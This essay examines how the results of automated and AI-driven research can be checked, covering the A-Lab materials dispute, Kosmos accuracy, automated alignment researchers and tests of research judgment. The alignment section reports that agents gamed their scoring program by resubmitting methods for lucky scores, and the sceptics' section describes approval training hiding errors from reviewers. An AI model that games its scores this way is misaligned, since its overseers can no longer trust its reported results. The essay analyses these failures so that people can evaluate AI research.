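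Forecasting one storm correctly is weak evidence that a model is good, because a poor model can do it by chance. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to share their errors, so a season contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. But more storms come every year, so the evidence builds up without anyone designing an experiment. A forecast of the climate in 2100 can be just as precise, but the people who make it will not live to check it.

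### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

New materials are harder to check. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published work generated up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with one simulated for the target. If the target made up half the sample or less, another program generated a better recipe.

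*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. In the original version, they claimed to have made 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and two more with human help.

Two months later, a group of chemists submitted a reanalysis of all 43 and concluded that none of them were new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). The most common problem was disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms share the same positions at random. The usual calculations can't represent a position that is half sodium and half potassium, so the databases list ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions. The disordered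 crystal's diffraction pattern may look very much like the one predicted for the ordered crystal. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known disordered materials.

They also objected to how the software tested its own success. It looked for evidence of the target, but a claim of novelty also requires evidence that no known material or mixture of known materials explains the pattern equally well.

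In their *Author Correction* to the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalyzed the patterns by hand, declared four results inconclusive, and removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. The count is now 36 of 57, including partly disordered versions of the targets.

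Much of the dispute was therefore about what the question was, as with Erdős problem 124. The A-Lab made something for most of its targets, but its builders meant something different by "new" than most readers did. The evidence is also disputed. Leeman and colleagues say that the A-Lab misidentified most of its products, while Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Powder diffraction alone may not be able to settle this. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds.

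In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Three compounds were new and had a structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth, whose composition chemists had reported in 1974, formed a structure that nobody had described before. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and most of the rest gave mixtures of other materials or patterns the team could not identify.

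Three of the 34 turned out to be known compounds. The team had used the databases to screen out known materials, but found the old papers on these three only in a later, more thorough search. One of the three was in the standard catalog of known crystals, but another database still labeled it "theoretical".

The success rate depends heavily on how people choose the targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that worked within one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of 16 as predicted. Another group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. In the formula above, expert knowledge of one family raises the share of true hypotheses, so a narrower search gives more reliable results.

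Screening the targets first could also have helped. One existing model estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. Its estimate was above 50 percent for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and 20 percent or less for the three new ones. An agent choosing from a long list could use such a model to discard many bad targets before anyone tries to make them.

### AI scientist systems

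Researchers have been trying to automate the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment for more than twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that chose and ran experiments on yeast genes and became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs.

Many recent systems use language models and do no laboratory work. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Robin alternates between reading papers and analyzing data, mainly to propose treatments for diseases. Its makers later built Kosmos, which is given a dataset and a broad goal. Its agents then spend up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. Finally, Kosmos writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind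 it.

To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
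| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable on interpretations, which are usually what a scientist wants from a report. Its accuracy rate for them is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35 and 80 percent. Errors also accumulate, so if a conclusion depends on five statements that each have a 79.4 percent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are right is about 32 percent. A Lean proof can depend on thousands of lemmas without this problem.

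One of the makers' own examples shows how an interpretation can go beyond the data. Cooling a mouse's brain protects it from injury, and Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from an experiment on this effect before the original researchers had published their work. It found the same pattern they had. Certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had increased, while the raw materials for recycling them had decreased. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides and ruled out that they were making more from scratch. But as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the dataset contained only the amounts at one moment, and telling the two processes apart requires measuring how fast each one runs. The arithmetic was sound, so rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem.

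Newer systems can produce far more than people can check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part they reviewed, but they estimate that reviewing the rest would take months. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

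People who use AI in smaller ways also spend time reviewing its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend, includes some tasks with a clear score and others without one. Anthropic has tested AI on both kinds.

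Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures with existing benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could read one another's results.

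The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. The program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 60 percent of both gaps scores 60 percent. A method that closes 100 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second scores only 45 percent, so an agent gains little by solving one benchmark and neglecting the other.

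The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best result was 65 percent on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

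For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

Chance also gave the agents an advantage, because they had about 150 scored methods per failure and the people had about four ideas. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of four about one. The unseen benchmark shows that the improvements are real, but the size of the agents' lead over people is much less certain.

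Some agents discovered for themselves that they could resubmit the same method and hope for a better score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun of an already good method reached the top three, though it was not among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. An agent gains nothing by resubmitting a failed proof to Lean, because the kernel will reject it again.

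### Choosing between research proposals

Results were much worse on Anthropic's test of research judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. In Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

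Researchers also found this hard, and at first they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68 percent on the preferences they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77 percent, the estimated human level on the final test. The 92 pairs in that test are therefore the ones where the better proposal is easiest to recognize. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures how well a model agrees with experts without testing whether the experts were right.

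Other tests also suggest that models are better at presenting ideas than at choosing them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote using literature up to 2025, and compared them with papers people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals only slightly lower on presentation, with the largest gap on expected success. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3, recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones, because it approved almost everything. With a harsher prompt, it recognized 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

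These results fit well with those of the automated researchers. An agent has to rely on its judgment about which method to try unless it has a reliable score, which lets it try 150 of them instead.

### The optimists' case

King argues that science suits AI because "nature is honest": an experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone, whereas a business rival or hacker might be. This is a real advantage, but the agent that chooses which results to report can still mislead people, as the agents that resubmitted their methods tried to do.

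Optimists also expect automation to make experiments much faster. According to *Materials Informatics* (2026), the automated chemist RoboChem can find good conditions for making 10 to 20 molecules in a week, which would take a student several months. Another automated laboratory can make and measure about 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. At that speed, it is practical to repeat every promising result.

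Cheap experiments also make two good habits easier to adopt. The first is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and method before seeing the result. Chen and colleagues made each agent in their system write a short paper about its method and locked the paper before training began, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. The second is testing predictions against results that are not yet public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates the probability that each of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics supports a given hypothesis.

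The other habit is replication by a second team, which removes lucky results and some systematic mistakes. It works best when the second team uses different instruments, because a second laboratory that ran the A-Lab's software on its own samples could easily have made the same mistakes about disorder.

### The sceptics' case

Many experiments are still slow. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) notes that automated laboratories are hard to scale up for materials that need high temperatures, complex processing or many steps. A faster robot also doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish between carrying out an experiment as planned, learning something from it, and having a record that supports the claim. For example, the Mars rover Perseverance drove about 90 percent of 32 kilometers using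 its automatic navigation. This is excellent evidence about the navigation, but it doesn't support any claim about the rocks.

The strongest objections concern claims that no single test can settle. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a powerful new model is safe is one such task, because people have to infer from benchmarks and simulations how the model will behave in situations too dangerous to try.

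Training on human approval could make this worse. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training removes those 90 because reviewers penalize them, and leaves the ten that reviewers can't see. The reports then look almost perfect, so people trust them more than they should. More reports may not help either, because agents built from the same model tend to miss the same mistakes.

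Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its mistakes through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. This kind of correction works well in physics, but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the correction may come too late. If a dangerous model is wrongly assessed as safe, people may find the mistake only after releasing it.

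### Which parts of science each case fits

The optimists are right about work whose results can be measured quickly and directly, such as improving the yield of a reaction, the efficiency of a solar cell or the accuracy of a five-day forecast. An agent can try many ideas in such work, as long as it reports how many it tried and someone else repeats the best results. Benchmarks for AI behavior also qualify, but only for questions about the benchmark itself.

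The sceptics are right about the long-term safety of a drug, most theories in psychology, and the behavior of AI systems more capable than today's. A broad search can still suggest hypotheses on these subjects, but testing each one is slow and expensive, so people have to choose a few to test. Models do poorly on TASTE, which is a reason not to let them make that choice yet.

Materials science falls between the two. Robots can make a sample within hours, but specialists may still need weeks to identify it. Showing that nobody has made it before requires the same kind of literature search as an Erdős problem does.

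A single project can also contain both kinds of work. In drug development, an agent could reasonably screen a million compounds against cells in a dish, because a cheap second test can remove most of the false findings. The few compounds that pass go on to trials in patients, which take years. Every false finding that gets that far exposes people to a drug that does not work.
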